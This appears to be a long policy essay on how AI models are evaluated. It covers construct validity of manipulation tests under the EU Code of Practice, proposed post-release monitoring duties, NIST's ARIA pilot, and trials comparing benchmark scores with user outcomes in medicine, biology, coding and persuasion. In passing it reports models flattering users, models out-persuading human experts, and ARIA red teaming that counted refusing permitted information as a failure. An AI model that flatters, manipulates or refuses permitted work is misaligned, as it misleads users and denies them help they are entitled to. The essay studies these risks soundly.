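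Samwald and colleagues suggest that developers can show internal validity by, for example, using large enough samples, testing for statistical significance, keeping test questions out of training data and repeating the evaluation under different conditions. Judging by Bean and colleagues' 16.0% figure, most academic benchmarks would need better statistics before a developer could rely on them. Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. To show it, Samwald and colleagues suggest, for example, that a developer give the test's data and code to the EU's AI Office or have outsiders repeat the test.

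The Code's list does not include construct validity. The Code's definition of external validity concerns whether results can stand in for "model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer could meet that definition by showing that its model writes equally persuasive messages inside and outside the laboratory, without finding out whether those messages distort anyone's beliefs. Finding out whether test scores predict what happens to users requires trials with people.

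The AI Office still has grounds to ask about construct validity, because the Code requires evaluation methods to be appropriate for the risk and free from shortcomings that could undermine the results. A persuasion score that can't distinguish accurate arguments from invented ones arguably fails both requirements. These requirements would be much easier to enforce if the Code named construct validity.

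The omission could also affect who tests a model. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is similarly safe to an earlier one, which requires, among other things, that the new model score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. If those benchmarks measure factual knowledge, a more manipulative model could meet this condition. The developer must also find no materially different way for the harm to occur and know of no change in the model that would make it more dangerous. These two conditions give some protection but depend heavily on the developer's judgement.

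The developer's report to the AI Office must explain how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each one, and more if the Office asks. An official checking a manipulation test could use this material as follows:

1. Ask for the developer's written definition of manipulation, including any parts of the Code's description that it leaves out. Bean and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers asks for the same kind of information.
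2. Read the samples. If every conversation consists of one message about a consumer product, the test has little to do with long political conversations.
3. Ask for evidence against the most likely alternative explanation, for example by comparing the results when the model argues for true claims and for false ones.
4. Have an outside evaluator measure the same concept by another method and investigate any large difference.

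Five samples may be enough to show that a test is unsuitable, but they are far too few to confirm a score. The third and fourth steps cost more, and officials would need to understand persuasion research to judge the answers. The Code requires a developer's testers to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and the AI Office would need both too. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is a starting point that suggests practices for designing, carrying out and documenting benchmarks and human uplift studies.

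State regulators in the US have weaker grounds for challenging a test, because their laws let developers choose the method. An official could show that a company skipped a test it had promised but would struggle to object that a test it ran measured the wrong thing. Licensing verifiers under the proposed FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a better opportunity to raise that objection.

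### Acting before measurement is mature

An obvious objection is that release decisions can't wait for a mature science of measurement. Developers keep releasing new models, while social scientists have argued about some of their concepts for decades. The Code provides for regulating under uncertainty. Its preamble invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the available scientific data can't yet fully assess, and the Code requires developers to add a safety margin for the limits of their tests. Wallach and coauthors have heard blunter objections from colleagues, including that current evaluations "kind of work and everyone uses them" and that there is no time or money to consult social scientists.

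Wallach and colleagues answer that evaluations that only roughly work are no longer good enough when so many people use these systems. Researchers who already think about their assumptions should find it easy to write them down. Consulting social scientists is optional, though Wallach and colleagues recommend it when the stakes are high. They admit that changing the field's habits will take a lot of work. AI tools may reduce some of that work. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, built two to help turn a broad concept into a measurable definition, a step they call demanding and resource-intensive.

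Weidinger and colleagues answer that people usually improve measurements by using them. Early thermometers gave different readings, which showed scientists that they needed a more reliable liquid. European regulators first judged a car's crashworthiness by how well it protected its occupants and later included pedestrians and cyclists. Similarly, if AI testers find that a model writes code that works but users often misunderstand it, they can start measuring how easy the code is to read. Weidinger and colleagues also want more public investment in shared tools, since good testing is expensive. Running HELM, a Stanford set of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

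This is a good answer for manipulation, because experimenters can measure people's beliefs now and improve the test later. It is weaker for biological attacks and loss of control, because nobody can check whether high scores predict such disasters until several have happened. A strict demand for predictive validity would therefore rule out the tests that supporters of narrow laws care about most, and it would give developers an easy way to dismiss a worrying result. Neither paper argues for delay, but most of Wallach's co-authors work at Microsoft and Weidinger works at Google DeepMind, and both companies could benefit from a rule that postponed testing until the science was settled.

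Wallach and colleagues concede that nobody can say exactly how much evidence of validity is enough, and argue that the standard should rise with the stakes. High stakes also make delay more dangerous. A law could deal with this by requiring a closer look after a worrying score, even on an unproven test, but counting a reassuring score towards release only if the developer could show that the test measured the risk.

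## The case for legal duties to evaluate models after release

The most direct way to find out whether test scores predict what happens outside a test is to watch people use the model. Some researchers therefore think evaluation should continue for as long as a model is in use. They treat pre-release tests as a first estimate to check against what people do with the model.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's immediate outputs, which benchmarks measure, from its "second-order effects", the longer-term consequences of using it, such as changes in how people behave or work. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should lead the monitoring of released models, because companies have few incentives to share what they know and civil society groups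 can't see company data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on such monitoring in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists problems that people have reported in released models, including invented facts, security flaws and a tendency to flatter users.

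None of these papers sets out a complete legal duty. Schwartz and colleagues propose testing hubs, Stein and colleagues discuss both voluntary and compulsory reporting, and Rao and colleagues describe obstacles without recommending legislation. The proposals from US politicians in 2026 are also incomplete. The FRONTIER Act's regular reports would cover only catastrophic risk, and California is still considering wider incident reporting. A working duty would have to specify when it applies, what data it requires, who carries out the evaluation, who sees the result and what must happen next.

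Suppose a developer tests a new assistant for help with weapons and hacking, then releases it, and over the next year millions of people start asking it about their prescription medicines. The developer didn't plan for this use, and its tests didn't cover it. Evaluation after release suits harms that people can notice and correct, so it can't replace early tests for catastrophic capabilities.

### Usage monitoring

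Somebody first has to notice the change. Stein and colleagues divide the relevant information into three kinds: which companies and industries have adopted a model, what people do with the products built on it, and what harms or wider changes follow. They call monitoring "interconnected" when analysts link all three. If a few models screen most job applications, for example, an analyst could combine that fact with data on who gets interviews.

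The duty could apply once a product reaches a certain size. The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest rules for online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. The data could mostly be counts: requests by industry and region, the share of requests for purposes such as therapy or CV screening, and how often the model uses tools such as a web browser. In the medicines example, a monthly count of health questions would be enough to reveal the trend.

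The developer often doesn't have this information. Duolingo built Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4, so Duolingo knows what its learners are doing, while OpenAI processes their requests and has to respect their privacy. When Microsoft hosts a model from the French company Mistral, the usage data passes through Microsoft's servers. A duty that applied only to developers would miss much of this information, so Stein and colleagues would ask hosts and application makers for data too.

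They suggest the UK's Office for National Statistics as a model for collecting this data. The office can legally require businesses to answer its surveys, and it already receives aggregated data from payment companies. A similar agency could publish national totals and keep each company's figures confidential. A rise in questions about medicine would give a health regulator a reason to order a study, though it wouldn't prove that anyone had come to harm.

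Choosing what to count is hard. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that nobody had agreed what to monitor, and warned that companies might measure whatever was easiest. Stein and colleagues propose that governments request a few figures, check whether they are useful and then revise the list.

### Incident reports

The EU and several US states already require some incident reports, but the states mostly limit theirs to catastrophic harm. A broader duty could apply whenever a company, doctor or user reasonably suspects that a model contributed to serious harm or nearly did. Investigators would need the conversation, the model version, any instructions the product added, and an account of what the person did afterwards.

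Incident reports are much more useful alongside usage data. Twenty reports of dangerous dosage advice would be alarming if 10,000 people had asked about doses, and less so if 50 million had. But even a low rate could justify a fix if the same mistake kept appearing.

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments begin cheaply by collecting cases from public sources, and consider compulsory reporting and an ombudsman for complaints later. Cases collected from public sources would be biased, because workshop participants told NIST that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers. Existing databases also use different criteria. Even a perfect database would miss a harm spread so thinly across thousands of people that no individual could recognise it.

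The regulator should see the full report. Other developers would need only enough detail to avoid the same failure, and attackers might learn how to cause it if more were shared. Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. Transport accident investigations have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, perhaps because reports help little where no institution can act on them.

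### Field evaluation

A cluster of reports about wrong doses would justify a planned study. Reports alone can't show whether people who use the assistant make more mistakes than they would with a search engine or the leaflet in the box.

Schwartz and colleagues describe how such a study could work. Hundreds or thousands of people use an AI system over several days or weeks. Researchers randomly assign them to different conditions, save the conversations, and ask participants what they thought and did afterwards. Annotators then label what happened in each conversation. In the medicines example, researchers might ask half of 2,000 volunteers to use the assistant and the other half to use their usual sources, then have pharmacists check both groups' decisions.

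The method that Schwartz and colleagues call field testing takes place in a protected test environment, so evaluators could also use it before release. A field evaluation in the stricter sense would follow patients using the assistant at home. It would be more realistic, but researchers would have less control and need stronger safeguards for patients.

Schwartz and colleagues want independent testers to do this work through hubs that bring together universities, companies and civil society. If a law required the study, the regulator and the public should see the results, and the company should have to fix any serious problem or explain why it hasn't. These studies are slow and expensive. One workshop participant told NIST that months can pass before an organisation approves even a study exempt from full ethics review. Schwartz and colleagues also concede that data from thousands of people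 wouldn't automatically reveal effects on democracy or the economy.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried a small version of this approach in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven AI applications to its pilot. The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. According to NIST (2025), these harmless tasks stood in for more serious risks: a spoiler represented private or dangerous information, a meal that ignored someone's diet represented harms from personalisation such as bias, and a false travel tip represented confident misinformation.

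The applications went through three levels of testing:

1. **Model testing** used fixed prompts. One set asked the meal planner for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, then changed the request to suit a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and a person with coeliac disease.
2. **Red teaming** used people who tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting the meal planner to include a forbidden ingredient. Refusing to give permitted information also counted as a failure.
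3. **Field testing** used people with ordinary goals. They planned a meal around their own diet and stopped when they felt they had what they needed. A questionnaire then asked whether the information seemed accurate, whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal.

Seven annotators labelled 508 of the resulting conversations. Even with such simple tasks, they often struggled to tell whether an application had broken its rules. Before calibration, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgements on that question.

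NIST then combined the labels and questionnaires into a risk score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the application is invalid or unreliable for its task. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain that each level of testing gets its own score and the highest of the three becomes the overall score. They published results for three of the applications:

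| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The travel planner and television guide looked safer with the fixed prompts than in sessions with people, while the meal planner looked much riskier. Greenberg and colleagues give three possible reasons for the meal planner's result: users may have missed problems that experts noticed, the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real requests. Some evidence supports the first. The meal planner's risk score was 2.03 based on field testers' own answers, but 3.56 based on annotators' readings of the same kind of session. However, field testers rated the television guide as riskier than the annotators did.

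The analysis used only 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions, and it didn't estimate uncertainty. Greenberg and colleagues therefore warn against using the scores to rank models, and some of the differences could be due to chance. The pilot also asked people whether they would cook the meal but didn't check whether they did. It shows that the three kinds of test can be run together and can give conflicting results, but it can't show which results were right.

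NIST's original plans were much larger, with field testing that might involve several thousand people over multiple sessions. The best available indication of the pilot's cost is its staffing. The news site Technical.ly reported that about 20 people would contribute, including students, none of them full-time. That doesn't show what a full-scale version would cost.

ARIA still exists, but its purpose seems to have shifted towards helping others run their own tests. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described the programme as providing resources for organisations to evaluate their systems, and in September it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. The document list on NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page covers only the pilot. In July, NIST (2026) announced a newer programme, which tests at the capability layer by measuring how well models perform on data their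 developers haven't seen. The agency also has fewer people to run a large trial. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported that it had lost more than 700 jobs since 2025.

A legislator couldn't simply make ARIA compulsory, because it is voluntary and has no pass mark. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that NIST doesn't intend it as a certification programme. Letting one agency choose what to study also carries a political risk. NIST's March presentation includes a White House instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the agency's AI risk framework.

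### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers could ask questions that neither a company nor a government agency wants to ask, but they now often depend on public sources. Stein and colleagues mention researchers who estimate use from web traffic or collect conversations from people who agree to share them. To find out whether older patients get worse medicine advice, a researcher would need data on how those patients use the models, as well as the model access that the EU Code provides.

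A legal duty could begin when a public body approves a researcher's question. The company would supply the necessary data, the researcher would analyze it, and both the regulator and the public would see the findings. The company could check the findings for personal information and security risks before publication but couldn't block them for being embarrassing. If the researcher found a serious problem, the company would have to respond as it would to one found in a field evaluation.

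This kind of access would also help counter selective disclosure. A company that chooses its own topics could publish a study of how its model helps programmers and never release one about lonely teenagers. The published study might be accurate but still leave the public with a misleading picture. Participants in NIST's workshops noted that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary.

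### Reassessment when use changes

A study of an assistant that answers questions about medicines may no longer apply once the assistant can order them. The EU Code already requires a new assessment when something seriously weakens the case for a model's safety. A law could also require one after changes that are easier to recognise, such as a new tool, memory that lasts between conversations, a move into healthcare or a sharp rise in use by children.

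The way people use a model can change without any decision by the company. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to record how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a system, and pointed out that the stakes depend on who the users are, such as children or doctors. They also wanted monitors to establish normal levels in advance and agree how large a change should lead to a review. Without a baseline, monitors could not tell whether questions about medicine had doubled.

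The company responsible for a change should normally do the new assessment. A pharmacy that connects a model to its ordering system, for example, knows more about that system than the model's developer does. The company would repeat the relevant tests and send the regulator the old and new results. If it is adding a feature, it can wait for the results before launching. If users have changed their habits on their own, the assistant is already in use, so the regulator may need to allow it to continue with temporary limits.

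The triggers for a new study have to be selective. Developers update models constantly, and workshop participants already found it hard to monitor new features as fast as suppliers added them. If every update required a new study, companies would either stop improving their products or submit the same paperwork each time.

### Private usage analysis

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and most would object to a government official reading those conversations. Officials could learn from usage in several ways without seeing the text, but each method loses some information.

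The most developed method is automated summarising. Anthropic's tool Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, and analysts see descriptions of the groups. An analyst might learn that many people ask about mixing painkillers with alcohol without reading any individual's question. Rao and colleagues quote Clio's designers, who describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. If a tool hides any group with fewer than 1,000 conversations, it protects people with unusual problems, but it also conceals a dangerous pattern that appears in only 300 conversations.

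Clio's designers also admit that it can't determine what users intend. A question about the largest safe dose of paracetamol could come from a worried parent, a nurse or someone considering suicide. Chat data can't show AI's full effects on society either, and patterns in one company's product may not hold for another's.

Another method is to ask people to donate their conversations. This gives researchers real text, but people who agree to share may differ from those who don't, and may avoid sensitive subjects. Removing names isn't enough to protect donors. Rao and colleagues cite research on one large collection in which automatic detectors of personal information mostly missed the sensitive material in sexually explicit stories. The times and details of an AI agent's actions might be enough on their own to identify someone.

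Researchers can avoid the privacy problem by giving agents artificial tasks and studying the resulting logs. This works well for finding out what an agent can do, but it doesn't show what people ask it to do.

### Trade secrets

Usage figures can be commercially valuable. If a company had to publish how often hospitals in each region used its model, a competitor could see where to look for customers. Companies may also have promised business customers not to share data, and some fear that disclosure would help people sue them.

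Stein and colleagues warn that when governments promise full confidentiality for this kind of monitoring, commercial interests can conflict with public safety. They add that some disclosure might help competition by showing new companies where there is demand. Much of the conflict disappears if the regulator sees detailed figures, the public sees totals, and the company has to publish any finding about a serious risk to users. A general trend in health questions is hardly a trade secret, although the list of hospitals that use the model might be.

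### Openly released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, change it and run it without the developer's knowledge. A legal duty couldn't make the developer provide usage data it never receives. Participants in NIST's workshops gave the example of people adapting models to generate child sexual abuse material, which many organisations don't monitor for.

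Many people still use open models through a company. Stein and colleagues point out that cloud providers host some of these models for customers and application makers run others on rented servers. In both cases a host processes the requests, so a duty on hosts could cover much ordinary use. It wouldn't cover people who run a model on their own computer, and it probably wouldn't cover those most determined to avoid monitoring.

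Surveys and studies of material posted online could fill part of the gap. But if they revealed a serious problem with an open model, the developer couldn't withdraw the copies people had already downloaded, so evaluating open models after release is a weak substitute for testing them beforehand.

### The comparison with drug surveillance

Supporters of continuing evaluation often point to medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps monitoring the safety of drugs after approving them. Stein and colleagues describe how the agency links doctors' reports about individual patients to data on whole populations. If it finds a problem, it can require a new warning or, in extreme cases, take the drug off the market.

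The comparison with drugs weakens when an investigator needs to know who has used the product. Prescription records usually show which drug a patient received, at what dose and when. A person might use the same AI model through a search engine, a work program and a companion app, with no record connecting any of them to that person's health. A drug also stays the same, whereas a developer might replace an AI model before a study of it is finished, and a deployer can change the model's behaviour with a few lines of instructions.

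Doctors also help patients recognise harm. A patient with an unexpected rash can ask a doctor whether the new tablets caused it, but someone who has slowly become more dependent on a chatbot may not notice anything to report. And a drug mostly affects the person who takes it, while an employer's AI system can harm job applicants who don't know it exists.

Drugs go through clinical trials before surveillance begins, so the comparison is a poor argument for replacing tests of AI models before release with monitoring afterwards. But drug surveillance offers a useful model for protecting privacy. In the FDA's Sentinel system, insurers and health organisations keep their own records, run the agency's queries on them and return the results. AI companies could answer approved questions from their own records in much the same way.

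### A sample duty

The following duty combines these proposals. Its numbers are only examples.

1. **Coverage.** The duty applies to any company that offers or hosts a general-purpose AI model with more than ten million monthly users in the country.
2. **Usage.** Every three months, the company gives the regulator a fixed set of counts showing how people use the model, including for health advice and by children where it knows their age. It doesn't hand over conversations.
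3. **Incidents.** The company reports any death or serious injury within 15 days of reasonably suspecting that the model contributed to it. Users and doctors can report directly to the regulator.
4. **Field evaluation.** If one of the listed uses doubles within a year, or incident reports suggest a pattern of serious harm, the regulator can order a study. Companies pay into a common fund, and the regulator chooses the evaluator.
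5. **Research.** Approved researchers can send questions for the company to run on its own data. The company returns totals, and an independent auditor checks that it ran the analysis correctly.
6. **Changes.** A company that adds a major tool or aims its product at a new group must first repeat any study that the change makes out of date.
7. **Response.** The regulator publishes the findings without personal information, trade secrets or details that would help attackers. Within 60 days, the company must fix the problem, restrict the use or publicly explain why neither is necessary. The regulator can reject the explanation and order a restriction.

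Under this duty, the assistant's developer would have to report the growth in medicine questions even if it had never promoted the product for health advice. Once the questions doubled, the regulator could order a trial comparing the assistant with people's usual sources. If the trial found that users with kidney disease often took too much of a common painkiller, the developer might have the assistant ask about kidney problems before discussing doses. The developer would then have to repeat the relevant part of the trial before allowing the assistant to order medicines.

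The common fund addresses Stein and colleagues' concern that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. Fixed counts prevent a company from reporting only flattering uses, and including hosts covers many users of open models. The law sets no pass mark, but the company must still respond to a bad result.

The regulator would still have to decide what counts as a serious problem. For example, the trial might estimate that the assistant gave dangerous advice to one user in 10,000 but helped many others who couldn't reach a doctor. The regulator would then have to judge how many dangerous answers were acceptable in return for that help.

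## Do model test scores predict results when people use the model?

Researchers have examined whether a model's test scores predict how well people do with it in medicine, biology, software development and persuasion. If they did, developers could skip most user studies, which are slow and expensive. The most useful experiments compare the model alone, people with the model, and people without it. In several of these experiments, a high score was a poor guide to what users achieved, particularly when users had to do much of the work themselves.

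### Medical advice for the public

Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues, including Payne and Parsons, published a randomised trial of medical advice in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Some of the 1,298 participants, all members of the public, consulted a language model about a medical scenario, while a control group used traditional sources of information. The researchers then checked whether participants had identified the likely condition and chosen a sensible next step, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E (University of Oxford, 2026).

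*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that these people did no better than the control group. It names the models as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024.

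The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information (Nature Asia, 2026). The models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. Users often didn't know which facts a model needed, and a test that supplies all the facts at the start can't reveal this problem.

Hua and colleagues show how this can happen with a newer model. In their scenario, a patient with diabetes has skipped an insulin injection and is vomiting, which could be a sign of a life-threatening emergency. In July 2026 they told ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". It replied with a long message that recommended small sips of water and bland food such as toast and bananas, and asked about major medical conditions only near the end. A patient who stopped reading before that question might never mention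 the diabetes.

People with medical training may lose less information. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know better which symptoms matter, though the tasks also differed from those in the Oxford trial.

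Even a better diagnosis doesn't guarantee that patients recover faster. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers a record system with a language model, and the rest used the same system without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the results slightly favoured the model, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Failures were rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement.

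### How a 95% score can become a 34% success rate

Suppose a model gives the right advice 95% of the time when it has all the relevant facts. Its users supply those facts 60% of the time, and they follow the advice 60% of the time. The share of cases with a good result is:

0.95 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.342, or about 34%

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that users who describe their symptoms well are no more likely than others to follow the advice, and that users follow right and wrong advice equally often. It also counts every case with missing facts as a failure, although a model might guess correctly and some people would choose well without its help.

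The success rate depends heavily on the independence assumption. With the same score of 95%, it rises to 57% if the people who supply the facts are exactly the people who follow the advice. It falls to 19% if those two groups overlap as little as possible, because only 20% of users then do both.

In this example, a perfect model would raise the success rate only from 34% to 36%. If users supplied the facts 90% of the time, perhaps because the model asked better questions, the rate would rise to 51%. The 60% figures are made up, so although the example's result is close to the Oxford trial's, it doesn't show how much information the trial's participants lost at each step.

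### Exam questions with and without users

In medical scenarios, people must decide what to mention, but test scores can be misleading even when users have the whole question in front of them. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. In the main study, 650 paid online workers answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

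When the models answered alone in their own words, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than the weaker model. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points if people could ask the chatbot immediately, and to 5 points if they first tried the question themselves. Users sometimes left out parts of the question, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. They also caught some mistakes, which helped the weaker model more because it made more of them. A company that compared the two models by their test scores might greatly overestimate how much more its staff would benefit from GPT-4o.

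The scores also poorly predicted which questions users would get right. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been around 0.9 if users' results had followed the same pattern as the model's.

When the researchers made the models reply with a single letter, the scores differed from users' results by an average of 21 points. Letting the models reply freely cut this to 10 points. Developers can therefore make a capability test more informative by making it resemble ordinary use, even without recruiting participants.

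### Simulated users

A developer could also have a second AI model play the user. This is much cheaper than a trial, and the EU's Code of Practice allows it. But simulated users did not predict the results of the Oxford trial. A simulated patient may describe its symptoms more clearly than a frightened person would, or answer all of the model's questions.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave the agents more positive feedback than people did.

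The errors can also make a model look worse. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested AI customer-service agents with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Compared with those results, simulated users made the agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a developer that relied on them could miss failures affecting those groups in particular.

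Some evidence supports simulating users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents. Simulators given profiles of real users, including their backgrounds and writing styles, rated AI assistants much as people did, with a correlation of 0.7. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on some of their participants' conversations, which raised its correlation with real users' accuracy by more than 20 points on new questions.

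Both results depended on data from people doing the same kind of task. Simulators may therefore help repeat a human study on many models, but developers shouldn't assume that simulators can replace the first human study.

### Novices in laboratory biology

Frontier AI laws focus more on biological weapons than on medical advice, and models already score very highly on biology tests. On one test of practical virology, a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Two studies from February 2026 examined how much models of that generation helped novices, and their results were very different.

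*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little biology experience. They worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The researchers assigned 47 participants at random to one condition for a task and had the other 10 alternate between conditions.

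Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to 17%. Their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the models often did better alone than novices did with them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone and novices with models scored 25%, so the novices left much of the models' ability unused.

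*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of help carried over to physical work. The eight-week trial, held in the summer of 2025, included 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Half had the internet alone, and half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Five tasks modelled parts of the process of making a virus. Participants worked without human instruction and chose which tasks to attempt, though some tasks opened only after they had succeeded at an earlier one. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

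Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the main outcome, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. Participants with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

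Both studies used models from mid-2025, so the larger effect in the first can't be due to newer models. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices struggled to recognise wrong answers and get useful help. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do laboratory work teaches more than reading instructions.

The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst risk from frontier models. People who use models well or have better tools might get more help.

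Developers' own trials have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 Anthropic trial with eight to ten people in each group. Participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues say that notable uplift in Anthropic's trials contributed to the company's decision to put Opus 4 in a stricter safety category.

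*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial, which the developer Reflection ran before launching its Beam model. Reflection asked novices to plan a hazardous biological project on paper, to see whether Beam helped them more than another model, Kimi K3. The sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and the difference between the models wasn't statistically significant. Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither model gave novices material help. A result this uncertain can't rule out such help, and regulators should be wary of developers that treat inconclusive trials as reassuring.

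### Experienced software developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found an effect in software development that hardly anyone had predicted. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

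Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of almost 40%. Models were doing well on programming benchmarks at the time, but those usually consist of self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. The programmers in this trial had to meet the standards of large projects they already knew very well.

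Becker and colleagues didn't run the models alone on the same tasks, so their trial tests the predictive value of scores less directly than the Oxford trial does. But it shows that asking users whether a model helps them can't replace measuring what they do.

The slowdown no longer applies to current tools. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

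METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true time savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay may also have discouraged people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

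Surveys don't require taking AI away from anyone, but they bring back the problem of self-reporting. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March. They estimated a 1.3-fold gain for a year earlier, around when the first trial measured a slowdown. Both findings could be right, because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed. METR still saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of the gains.

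### Persuasion against human experts

In the medical and biology studies, people had to use the model's answers to do something. When a model tries to persuade someone, that person only has to read and reply, so there are fewer steps that could reduce the effect of the model's ability.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

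The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversation. The table shows how people did.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
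| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment, while the other leads come from a combined analysis. The debaters could choose the issues, research them in advance and win cash prizes. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them.

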